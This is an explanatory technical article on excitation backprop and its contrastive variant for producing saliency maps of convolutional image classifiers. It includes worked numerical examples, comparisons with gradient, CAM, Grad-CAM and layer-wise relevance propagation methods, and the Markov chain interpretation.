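# Excitation backprop and contrastive top-down attention: how winning probabilities are passed back through a network, and what the resulting maps show

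## What is a class saliency map, and where does top-down winner selection come from?

Excitation backprop finds which parts of an image account for an image classifier's score for a class such as "elephant". It starts at the class's output in a neural network and sends a probability backward, layer by layer, to a layer that still has a spatial layout. The result can be drawn over the image as a heat map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, together with a contrastive version that subtracts a map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant". Such heat maps are usually called saliency maps, but they called theirs "attention maps" because they took the idea from a model of human visual attention. The name is unrelated to the attention layers of transformers.

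### A convolutional image classifier

The classifiers in question are convolutional neural networks, layered functions that turn the pixels of an image into one number per class. Their basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$:

$$a_i=\varphi\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,a_j+b_i\Big)$$

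Here $a_j$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $b_i$ is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and afterward only the activations change from image to image. The usual choice of $\varphi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Activations after a ReLU are therefore never negative, so one such neuron can lower another's total only through a negative weight, a property that excitation backprop relies on heavily.

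In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. Pooling layers then shrink the maps by replacing each small neighbourhood with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling).

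*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical convolutional network. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which after pooling leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. After four more convolutional layers, there are 256 maps of 6 by 6. Each neuron in these final maps depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field, and responds to things like keyboards or dogs, while neurons in the early layers respond to edges and corners. Next come two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, and then an output layer with one neuron per class. The total at output neuron $c$ is the class score $S_c$. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

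Fully connected layers mix information from all positions, so the output has no spatial layout. A high score for "dog" doesn't show whether the dog is on the left or the right, or whether the score came from the dog rather than from its leash and a park bench.

### The question behind a saliency map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on a trained classifier's score for a given class. It uses the class score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

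The most literal way to measure the influence of part of an image is to cover it and see how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test images and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". The result has a clear meaning, but the network has to run again for every position of the square. The backward methods below need much less computation, but their inventors had to decide what "influence" means inside the network, and each method defines it differently.

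In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So two heat maps for the same image and class can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

### Methods that came before, and one that came just after

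**Gradient saliency.** Simonyan and colleagues started from the easy case. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The saliency of the pixel at $(x,y)$ is the largest derivative, in absolute value, over the colour channels $h$:

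$$M_{xy}=\max_h\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{xyh}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

A large value means that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot. This measures sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as showing what produced the score, because a pixel can contribute to a high score that barely responds to small changes in it. Taking the absolute value also hides whether increasing the pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

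Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to see what excites a neuron inside a network. The method keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. It puts pooled values back where the maxima had been, applies a ReLU to the backward signal and applies the same filters transposed. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the ReLU rules of deconvolution and the gradient into a third rule, called guided backprop.

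Write $X$ for the input to a ReLU on the way up and $R$ for the signal that arrives from above on the way down, and let $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ be one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. For three neurons with $X=(1,2,-4)$ and $R=(3,-1,2)$, the rules give:

| Method | Signal below the ReLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $R\cdot\mathbf 1(X>0)$ | $(3,-1,0)$ |
| Deconvolution | $R\cdot\mathbf 1(R>0)$ | $(3,0,2)$ |
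| Guided backprop | $R\cdot\mathbf 1(X>0)\cdot\mathbf 1(R>0)$ | $(3,0,0)$ |

Guided backprop produces sharper pictures than deconvolution. Neither computes a true derivative any more.

**Class activation mapping.** Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, changed the network instead. They removed the fully connected layers and put in global average pooling, which reduces each of the last feature maps to a single number. The class score is then a weighted sum of those numbers. With $A^k_{xy}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w^c_k$ for the weight from map $k$ to class $c$, and leaving out the bias and the constant factor of the average,

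$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\sum_{x,y}A^k_{xy}=\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{xy}$$

The map $M_c$ requires no backward pass through the deep layers, and its values add up to the class score. However, the method requires retraining the network, which usually lowers classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the three modified networks and 13 by 13 in the other.

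**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who already knew excitation backprop and compared their method with it, did away with the retraining. They average the derivatives of the score over each feature map's $Z$ positions and use the averages as weights:

$$L_c(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_{xy}\Big),\qquad \alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{xy}}$$

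In a network with global average pooling, the derivative is $w^c_k$ at every position, so $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k$ and Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map, except that its final ReLU removes negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues criticized older methods such as guided backprop, which produces nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" when an image contains both.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the score as a quantity to divide up. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score. Each neuron $i$ then hands its relevance $R_i$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

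$$R_{j\leftarrow i}=R_i\,\frac{a_jw_{ji}}{\sum_k a_kw_{ki}}$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and the relevances in each layer add up to the score. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. But if the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the inputs receive 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues knew that the formula must be modified when the denominator vanishes, and they defined their method as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out in *There and Back Again* that one of those rules is also the backward rule of excitation backprop, which Zhang and colleagues reached from a quite different starting point.

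### Selective Tuning: one downward pass, fixed winners

That starting point was Selective Tuning, a model of visual attention in humans and other primates that John Tsotsos and colleagues developed from 1990 onward. Its main early paper, *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning* (1995), presents attention as a way to optimise the search that vision requires.

The model addresses the same loss of location that affects image classifiers. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Attending to visual motion*, explain why an upward pass alone cannot recover location. Receptive fields overlap, so one strong stimulus excites several neurons in the next layer and more in the layer after that. The strongest response at the top still shows that something is there, but its position and extent have blurred. They think a single upward pass is enough to detect whether an item is present, but the model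 also needs a downward pass to localise it.

Tsotsos, Pomplun and colleagues (2002), in *Attending to Motion*, set out the cycle:

1. The stimulus activates the network from the bottom up.
2. The neurons of the top layer compete across the whole visual field, and the strongest response wins. This is a winner-take-all process.
3. The winner starts a new competition among its own direct inputs. The model suppresses the connections that do not contribute to the winner, and repeats the step layer by layer down to the input.
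4. A second upward pass processes the selected stimulus, now without interference from its surroundings.

The model moves to the next item in the scene by inhibiting the winning pathway for one cycle, so that the second strongest response wins instead.

"One winner per stage" is roughly right for step 3 but slightly too strict. *Attentional Modulation and Selection* (Rothenstein and Tsotsos, 2014) describes a version in which the competition sorts responses into bins of width $\theta$, and everything in the top bin wins. With responses of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 and $\theta=0.1$, the first two could both survive, so the winner is often a region rather than a single point. The paper also traces the idea of following connections back down through a network to Fukushima's Neocognitron, an early layered vision network, and before that to Milner. Under either description, each neuron is either selected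 or not selected, so the resulting map has only a yes or a no at each place in the image.

### Drawing the winner at random

Zhang and colleagues kept the downward pass but made the selection at each step random, with larger contributions more likely to win. Each neuron's score is its probability of being a winner, called the marginal winning probability. If three inputs contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a winning neuron, a strict winner-take-all rule gives them 1, 0 and 0, while the random rule gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One backward pass computes these probabilities exactly, so no sampling is needed.

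Graded values matter most when comparing two maps. Suppose the fixed rule selects the same region for "zebra" and "elephant". Subtracting one map from the other then leaves nothing. Under the random rule, that region might hold 0.6 of the probability for one class and 0.4 for the other, so subtraction leaves a difference. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for changing the rule, because soft maps can show small differences between classes and their contrastive method depends on that.

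Excitation backprop omits much of Selective Tuning. It does not suppress losing connections or run a second upward pass. It leaves the activations unchanged, and its backward pass only divides up credit for them. The biological evidence for Selective Tuning, such as the suppressed zone around an attended item, therefore does not support the claim that an excitation backprop map describes a classifier correctly, which has to be tested separately.

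A graded map doesn't strictly require chance either. *STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) applies Selective Tuning itself to convolutional networks, with deterministic selection. For each active neuron, it keeps the inputs with the largest positive contributions, adding them up until they outweigh the negative ones, and discards the rest. It then narrows the remaining inputs further, to one connected region in convolutional layers, and divides the signal among them in proportion to their contributions. On the GoogLeNet network, its error in locating ImageNet objects was 38.6 percent, against 38.7 for the non-contrastive maps of Zhang and colleagues. This suggests that proportional sharing accounts for much of the localization accuracy and that the random draw is mainly a convenient way to justify the sharing, though a single benchmark can't settle that.

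### Locating an object and explaining a score

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they ultimately wanted maps good enough to locate objects, not just to visualise a classifier's decision. Their main test, the pointing game, fits that goal because it counts a hit when the highest point of a map falls on an object of the named class.

Locating an object and showing a classifier's evidence require different maps when the classifier relies on something other than the object. In one image, the map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, because faucets and sinks often appear together. The paper lists this as a failure. In another, the map for "father" highlighted the child, which the paper takes as a sign of what the classifier had learned about fathers. Both readings are reasonable, but they serve different aims. If a classifier recognises sinks by their faucets, a faithful map of its evidence should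 highlight the faucet and not the sink.

To test whether a map explains a classifier's output, we therefore have to compare the map with the classifier's behaviour rather than with outlines people drew around objects. We can cover the highlighted region and check whether the score falls, or alter the network's weights and check whether the map changes. A method that just favours prominent objects could point to the right object in simple scenes and still fail both checks.

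## How does excitation backprop compute a winning probability for each neuron?

The random draw in excitation backprop starts at an output neuron such as "zebra", picks one of the neurons that feed it, and repeats this step from each neuron it picks, moving toward the image. Because the process runs backward, the neuron nearer the output is called the parent and the neurons that feed it are its children. Most neurons have many parents, so the method adds up a neuron's chances of winning through each of them.

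### What the method assumes about neurons

Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are never negative, which is true of any neuron with a ReLU. They also assume that each neuron detects some visual feature, and that a stronger activation means a more confident detection. They base this second assumption on earlier studies of what neurons in trained networks respond to.

The calculation requires only the assumption that activations are not negative. A negative activation could produce a negative probability, and the sign of a weight would no longer show whether a child neuron excites or inhibits its parent.

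The meaning of the result depends on the assumption about confidence. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on almost every image and has a positive weight to "zebra". It will receive a large share of the probability each time, although its activity is poor evidence that this particular image contains a zebra. The calculation would still work, but the map would be harder to interpret.

### Dividing a parent's probability among its children

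A connection is excitatory if its weight is zero or positive, and inhibitory if its weight is negative. Suppose that neuron $i$ has just won. Each child $j$ with an excitatory connection added $a_jw_{ji}$ to the total at $i$, where $a_j$ is the child's activation and $w_{ji}$ the weight, and the rule makes the child's chance of winning next proportional to that amount. The chances have to add up to one, so the rule divides by the sum of all such amounts:

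$$P(a_j\mid a_i)=\begin{cases}Z_i\,a_j\,w_{ji} & \text{if } w_{ji}\ge 0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Z_i=\frac{1}{\sum_{k:\,w_{ki}\ge 0}a_k\,w_{ki}}$$

Inside $P(\cdot)$, the symbol $a_j$ stands for the event that neuron $j$ wins. Everywhere else it is the neuron's activation.

A child neuron receives winning probability from a parent only if its activation and the weight connecting them are both positive. The weight reflects how much the child's feature counts toward the parent, and the activation reflects how strongly that feature is present in the image. Training has already set the weights, and an ordinary forward pass supplies the activations, so the calculation adds no parameters and requires no further training.

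The marginal winning probability, or MWP, of neuron $j$ is the sum over its set of parents $\mathcal P_j$:

$$P(a_j)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal P_j}P(a_j\mid a_i)\,P(a_i)$$

The formula works downward from the output, where the user must supply a starting distribution of probabilities, called the top-down signal. This distribution usually puts all the probability on one class, but it can be spread out. When Zhang and colleagues applied their classifiers to images of arbitrary shape, each class had a grid of output values instead of a single one. They used the target class's grid of confidences as the top-down signal.

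### A network with a zebra and an elephant

The calculation can be done by hand for a small network with two image locations, L with a zebra and R with an elephant. Each location has activation 2. Three hidden ReLU neurons take input from both locations, and two class outputs take input from all three hidden neurons. The biases are zero.

| Hidden neuron | Weight from L | Weight from R | Activation | Weight to zebra | Weight to elephant |
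|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The zebra score is $1\cdot2+2\cdot1-1\cdot1=3$. The elephant score is $1\cdot2-1\cdot1+2\cdot1=3$ as well, so the classifier finds both classes equally well supported.

To explain the zebra score, we put a probability of one on the zebra output. Its excitatory contributions are 2 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$. The weight from $h_3$ is negative, so we exclude $h_3$. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 4, gives the hidden neurons MWPs of $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$.

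One layer down, L and R each contribute 1 to $h_1$, so half of its probability goes to each. L contributes 2 to $h_2$ and R contributes −1, so L gets everything that $h_2$ has to pass on:

$$P(L)=0.5\cdot0.5+0.5\cdot1=0.75,\qquad P(R)=0.5\cdot0.5+0.5\cdot0=0.25$$

The elephant map is the mirror image, with $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$ on the hidden neurons and $(0.25,\,0.75)$ on the locations. Each map is highest at the location of its own animal.

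R gets its 0.25 through $h_1$, which responds to either animal. The calculation leaves out the two routes by which R lowers the zebra score, so the 0.25 doesn't mean that the elephant raised that score. If the activation at R drops to zero, the hidden activations become 1, 2 and 0, and the zebra score rises from 3 to 5.

The same change shows how the gate depends on the image. With R at zero and the weights unchanged, the zebra output receives 1 from $h_1$ and 4 from $h_2$, so the hidden MWPs become $(0.2,\,0.8,\,0)$ and L gets all the probability.

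### The random walk behind the numbers

If we repeated the draw for "zebra" a thousand times on the original image, about 500 runs would pass through $h_1$, with half ending at L and half at R. The other 500 or so would pass through $h_2$ and end at L. In total, about 750 runs would end at L and 250 at R, consistent with the MWPs.

A real classifier has too many routes to list, since three successive fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons already contain a billion. The sum over parents avoids listing them because it uses only the total probability at each parent.

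Zhang and colleagues identify the process as an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, and it is absorbing if it can always reach some state that it never leaves. Here the states are neurons, and the walk ends when it reaches the bottom layer. Let $Q$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among all the neurons above that layer. The standard theory gives the expected number of visits to neuron $j$ by a walk that starts at neuron $i$ as the entry $(i,j)$ of

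$$N=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}Q^k=(I-Q)^{-1}$$

A feedforward network has no loops, so a walk can visit each neuron at most once, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit. The infinite sum also stops after as many terms as there are layers. In the example, $Q^2$ is zero because two steps from an output always lead to L or R. Excitation backprop therefore computes the probabilities layer by layer without the matrix $N$, which is useful for proofs about the method.

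One thing it shows is that the MWP is a linear function of the top-down signal. We can see this directly by writing the signal as a row vector and the transition probabilities of each layer as a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the first matrix correspond to zebra and elephant, and those of the second to $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Replacing the signal $(1,\,0)$ with an even mixture $(0.5,\,0.5)$ gives $(0.5,\,0.5)$ on the locations, the average of the two class maps. One backward pass can compute any weighted combination of maps in the same way, including a difference. The contrastive version uses this to subtract the map of the dual unit, an imagined output for "not this class".

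The linearity holds for one image at a time, because the matrices contain that image's activations. Adding the maps of two images therefore does not give the map of a picture that combines them.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) generalises the walk by treating backward explanation as a game between two players. Excitation backprop is the special case with no opponent, and adding the opponent lets negative weights have an influence.

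### Five steps for one layer

For computation, it helps to write $w^+_{ji}=\max(w_{ji},0)$ and $p_j$ for $P(a_j)$. Putting the conditional probability into the sum over parents and moving $a_j$ to the front gives

$$p_j=a_j\sum_{i\in\mathcal P_j}w^+_{ji}\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_k w^+_{ki}\,a_k}$$

Zhang and colleagues compute this for a whole layer in five steps. The numbers below are for passing the zebra signal from the hidden neurons, whose MWPs are $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, to the locations.

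1. Replace every negative weight with zero. L now has weights $(0.5,\,1,\,0)$ to the three hidden neurons, and R has $(0.5,\,0,\,1)$.
2. Run the layer forward with these weights and without the bias. With activations of 2 at both locations, the totals are $X=(2,\,2,\,2)$.
3. Divide the MWPs of the hidden neurons by these totals, which gives $Y=(0.25,\,0.25,\,0)$.
4. Send $Y$ backward through the same weights. L gets $0.5\cdot0.25+1\cdot0.25=0.375$, and R gets $0.5\cdot0.25=0.125$.
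5. Multiply by the activations of the locations. The result is $(0.75,\,0.25)$.

The totals in step 2 can differ from the activations in the original forward pass. Neuron $h_2$ has an activation of 1 but a total of 2, because the total leaves out the −1 from R. The method therefore has to run each layer forward again instead of reusing stored values.

Every deep learning library already implements steps 2 and 4, since training a network requires both. Convolutional layers can therefore use their usual fast routines, without building the huge weight matrix equivalent to the convolution. The PyTorch code in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* follows the five steps almost line by line, and adds $10^{-20}$ to the totals before dividing to avoid division by zero.

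### Layers without ordinary weights

A ReLU has one input and one output, so the winner's only child is its own input and the probability passes through unchanged. Zhang and colleagues treat a ReLU as in a gradient calculation, which blocks the signal wherever the neuron was inactive, while Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) state in *When Explanations Lie* that methods of this type apply no such block. Both procedures give the same result because a neuron with zero activation has already received zero probability in step 5. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the Zennit library passes signals straight through activation functions in its relevance propagation presets but not in its excitation backprop preset.

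A max pooling neuron copies the largest of its inputs, so that input is its only child and gets all of its probability. If a pool contains activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the four inputs get shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Here the method is as strict as the deterministic winner-take-all of Selective Tuning, since even an input only slightly smaller than the largest gets nothing.

**Average pooling** computes a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the five steps apply unchanged. The same four inputs would get 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. An ordinary gradient would be the same for all four, including the inactive one.

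Some older networks use local response normalisation, which multiplies each activation by a positive factor $s_i$ that depends on the activity of neighbouring neurons. Zhang and colleagues ignore this factor and pass the probability to the neuron whose activation it rescaled, so the neighbours get no credit for their effect through $s_i$. Later networks instead use batch normalisation and skip connections, which need their own rules.

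### Biases, dead ends and negative activations

Biases affect the activations in the forward pass, but the backward rule does not include them. Suppose $h_1$ had weights of 0.25 from each location and a bias of 1. Its activation would still be $0.5+0.5+1=2$, with half of it due to the bias. The backward pass would divide all of $h_1$'s probability between L and R, so the map would attribute the bias's contribution to the image.

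A positive bias can also keep a neuron active when none of its excitatory inputs are. Suppose we add a fourth hidden neuron to the example, with weights of −0.5 from both locations, a bias of 3 and a weight of 4 to "zebra". Its activation is $-1-1+3=1$. The zebra output now receives excitatory contributions of 2, 2, 0 and 4, so the new neuron gets half the probability. It has no excitatory child to pass this to. Zhang and colleagues set $Z_i$ to zero in such cases, so the probability is lost. L ends up with 0.375 and R with 0.125, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

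The shortfall measures how much of the probability reached neurons with no positive input to explain their activity. Rescaling the map for display would hide the shortfall. If the class output itself has no active excitatory input, the entire map is zero.

Excitation backprop assumes that activations are never negative, but some activation functions, such as tanh, take values from −1 to 1. For these functions, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing $a_j$ with $a_j+\lambda$ in the conditional probability. They define $\lambda$ as the minimum of the activation function, but the formula works only if $\lambda$ is the absolute value of that minimum, which for tanh is 1 rather than −1.

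The slip could produce wrong probabilities without causing an error message. For example, suppose two children have tanh activations of 0.8 and −0.4 and equal positive weights. With $\lambda=1$, the shifted values are 1.8 and 0.6, and the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. With $\lambda=-1$, the shifted values are −0.2 and −1.4. Dividing each by their sum gives positive shares of 0.125 and 0.875, which look like valid probabilities but favour the weaker neuron. The problem doesn't arise for a sigmoid, because its values lie between 0 and 1 and both readings give $\lambda=0$.

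Even the correct shift gives a tanh neuron with an activation of zero a value of 1 in the competition, although the neuron adds nothing to its parent.

### From neurons to a map

A convolutional layer has one neuron per feature map at each position. Zhang and colleagues add up the marginal winning probabilities (MWPs) of the neurons at each position to make a two-dimensional map. If no probability has been lost on the way to the layer, the map's values add up to one and form a histogram of where the random walk crosses the layer.

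The calculation could in principle continue down to the first layer of neurons, but not to the pixels, because the classifiers subtract the average pixel value from their input, which makes some pixel values negative. A pixel with value −40 and weight 0.1 would contribute −4, which can't be a share of a probability. With a weight of −0.1, the same pixel would raise its parent's total by 4, but the rule would still exclude it because the weight is negative.

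Zhang and colleagues usually stop well before that point, which also saves computation. In VGG16, a widely used convolutional classifier, their maps for "tabby cat" are coarse when taken from higher layers and pick out small features more precisely when taken from lower ones. The theory of the random walk doesn't determine which layer to use, so they chose one for each network by trying several on held-out images. They settled on the fourth pooling layer for VGG16 and the second for GoogLeNet, then enlarged the maps to the size of the image by interpolation.

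### The same rule in relevance propagation

One of the rules that Bach and colleagues gave for layer-wise relevance propagation handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the form that later papers use, a child $j$ receives the relevance

$$R_j=\sum_i\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{ji})^+}{\sum_k(a_kw_{ki})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{ji})^-}{\sum_k(a_kw_{ki})^-}\right)R_i,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

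where $(\cdot)^+$ and $(\cdot)^-$ are the positive and negative parts. The condition on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the second fraction disappears. If the activations are also non-negative, the positive part of $a_jw_{ji}$ is simply $a_jw^+_{ji}$, and what remains is

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{a_j\,w^+_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k\,w^+_{ki}}\,R_i$$

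This is the excitation backprop formula with $R$ in place of $p$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, pointed out the match and noted that it depends on non-negative activations. With negative inputs the two formulas differ, because the terms kept in the formula for $R$ depend on the sign of the product of input and weight, while those kept in excitation backprop depend only on the sign of the weight.

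The rule has a third origin, which gave it the name "$z^+$ rule". Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, asked how much each input would have to change to switch a ReLU neuron off. They reduced every input with a positive weight by the same fraction $t$ until the neuron's total reached zero, and left the other inputs unchanged. Input $j$ then lowers the total by $t\,a_jw^+_{ji}$. These drops must add up to the neuron's relevance $R_i$, which here equals its activation, so $t=R_i/\sum_k a_kw^+_{ki}$, and each input's share matches the formula above.

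In the example, neuron $h_2$ has an activation of 1, the sum of 2 from L and −1 from R. Reducing L's contribution from 2 to 1 brings the activation to zero, so L gets all of the relevance. The random draw also selected L, but for a different reason.

The derivation requires a bias of zero or less. The extra neuron with a bias of 3 violates this condition, and because it has no positive inputs to reduce, nothing can switch it off. The winning probability also vanishes in this case. For deeper networks, the argument is only approximate, because Samek and colleagues have to treat a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, when that factor depends slightly on the activations below. So the rule exactly describes probabilities in a random walk, but interpreting it as a division of the class score is less well justified.

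In practice, the two methods differ in a few ways that can change the picture.

Excitation backprop starts at 1, while relevance propagation starts at the class score. For "zebra", with a score of 3, the relevances at L and R are 2.25 and 0.75, three times the MWPs, so the maps look identical after rescaling. The difference shows when a score is low or negative. In the version of the image without the elephant, the elephant score is $1\cdot1-1\cdot2+2\cdot0=-1$. Excitation backprop still distributes a total probability of 1. The only active neuron with a positive weight to "elephant" is $h_1$, so all of the probability goes to $h_1$ and from there to L. The "elephant" map therefore highlights the zebra at full strength, whereas relevance propagation would assign −1 to L. An MWP map doesn't show whether the classifier found the class, so we have to check the score separately.

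*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a relevance propagation procedure that sets the bias to zero and matches the five steps above, but the original rule of Bach and colleagues includes a positive bias in the denominator. Under that original rule, in the version of $h_1$ with a bias of 1, the bias would absorb half the relevance and the other half would reach L and R. The 2017 paper also describes a newer rule for max pooling, which divides relevance in proportion to the activations in the pool. Activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0 would then receive shares of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, whereas excitation backprop gives everything to the first.

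Relevance propagation normally continues to the pixels. For that last step, Montavon and colleagues derived a separate rule for inputs with a known range. The rule subtracts the lowest possible value from the pixel if the weight is positive and the highest possible value if the weight is negative, then multiplies the difference by the weight, so no contribution can be negative. With a range from −120 to 135, a pixel of −40 would contribute $80\cdot0.1=8$ through a weight of 0.1 and $-175\cdot(-0.1)=17.5$ through a weight of −0.1.

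Users of relevance propagation often combine several rules in one network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) specifies that relevance propagation matches excitation backprop when every layer uses $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$. Experiments with that setting are then also evidence about excitation backprop, provided that both methods treat biases and pooling layers the same way and their maps come from the same layer.

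## What does the contrastive version subtract, and why does that help?

Zhang and colleagues ran the plain method on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, using a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet photographs. The map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. The small example network has a milder version of this problem because $h_1$, which responds to both animals, passes 0.25 of the "elephant" probability to the zebra's location. Other methods have this problem too. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) found that many widely used saliency methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

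The contrastive version tries to remove such misplaced credit by subtracting a map for "not elephant".

### The dual unit

A classifier has no output for "not elephant", so Zhang and colleagues add a hypothetical one, the dual unit. It takes input from the same neurons as the elephant output, through the same weights with their signs reversed. It is used only in the backward pass, needs no training and doesn't change any activations. Inputs that lower the elephant score excite the dual unit. Excitation backprop passes no probability to these inputs when it starts from "elephant", but it can when it starts from the dual unit.

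For a class $c$, let $w_j$ be the weight from neuron $j$ in the layer below, with $w_j^+=\max(w_j,0)$ and $w_j^-=\max(-w_j,0)$. Write $\bar c$ for the dual unit. The two units divide their probability as follows:

$$P(a_j\mid c)=\frac{a_jw_j^+}{E_c},\qquad P(a_j\mid\bar c)=\frac{a_jw_j^-}{I_c},\qquad E_c=\sum_k a_kw_k^+,\quad I_c=\sum_k a_kw_k^-$$

$E_c$ is the total evidence for the class at this layer, and $I_c$ is the total evidence against it. Apart from the bias, the class score is $E_c - I_c$.

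Now let $P_0$ be the top-down signal as a row vector, $P_1$ the matrix of transition probabilities from the outputs to the layer below, and $\bar P_1$ the same matrix for the dual units. The matrices $P_2,P_3,\dots$ for the lower layers are the same in both cases, because only the output weights have changed sign. The class map $C$ and the dual map $\bar C$ are therefore

$$C=P_0\,P_1\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1},\qquad \bar C=P_0\,\bar P_1\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}$$

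and their difference is

$$C-\bar C=P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}$$

This is the contrastive marginal winning probability, or c-MWP. To compute it, we apply the excitation rule twice at the top layer, subtract one result from the other, and send the difference down through the rest of the network in one pass. Some values are negative, so the signal is no longer a probability distribution, but the five steps for each layer still work on negative numbers. At the end, the method sets negative values in the map to zero.

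For "zebra" in the example network, the output weights are $(1,2,-1)$ and the dual weights are $(-1,-2,1)$. Only $h_3$ excites the dual unit, so $h_3$ gets all of the dual's probability. The class distribution on the hidden neurons was $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, and subtracting $(0,\,0,\,1)$ leaves $(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1)$. One more step gives the values at the locations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

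After truncation, the map is $(0.75,\,0)$. The value at the elephant's location has dropped from 0.25 in the plain map to 0. The map for "elephant" is the mirror image, $(0,\,0.75)$.

Facebook's code gets the same result with more computation. It flips the signs of the last layer's weights, runs the network forward and backward, and stores the signal at a chosen "contrast layer". Then it restores the weights, runs the network again, and subtracts the stored signal when the backward pass reaches that layer. Because every step below the output is linear, the choice of contrast layer doesn't affect the map. The code adds up the feature maps at each position before it removes negative values, so positive and negative signals at the same position can still cancel.

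### Where the cancellation happens

Zhang and colleagues say that the subtraction cancels neurons that win for both "elephant" and "non-elephant". This cancellation can't happen in the layer just below the output. Each weight there is positive, negative or zero, so no neuron can receive probability from both a class and its dual. In the example, no neuron has nonzero probability in both $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0,\,1)$.

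The overlap appears in lower layers, where neurons with opposite effects on the class take input from the same locations. The elephant's location passes activity to both $h_1$, which raises the zebra score, and $h_3$, which lowers it. That location therefore receives 0.25 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_3$.

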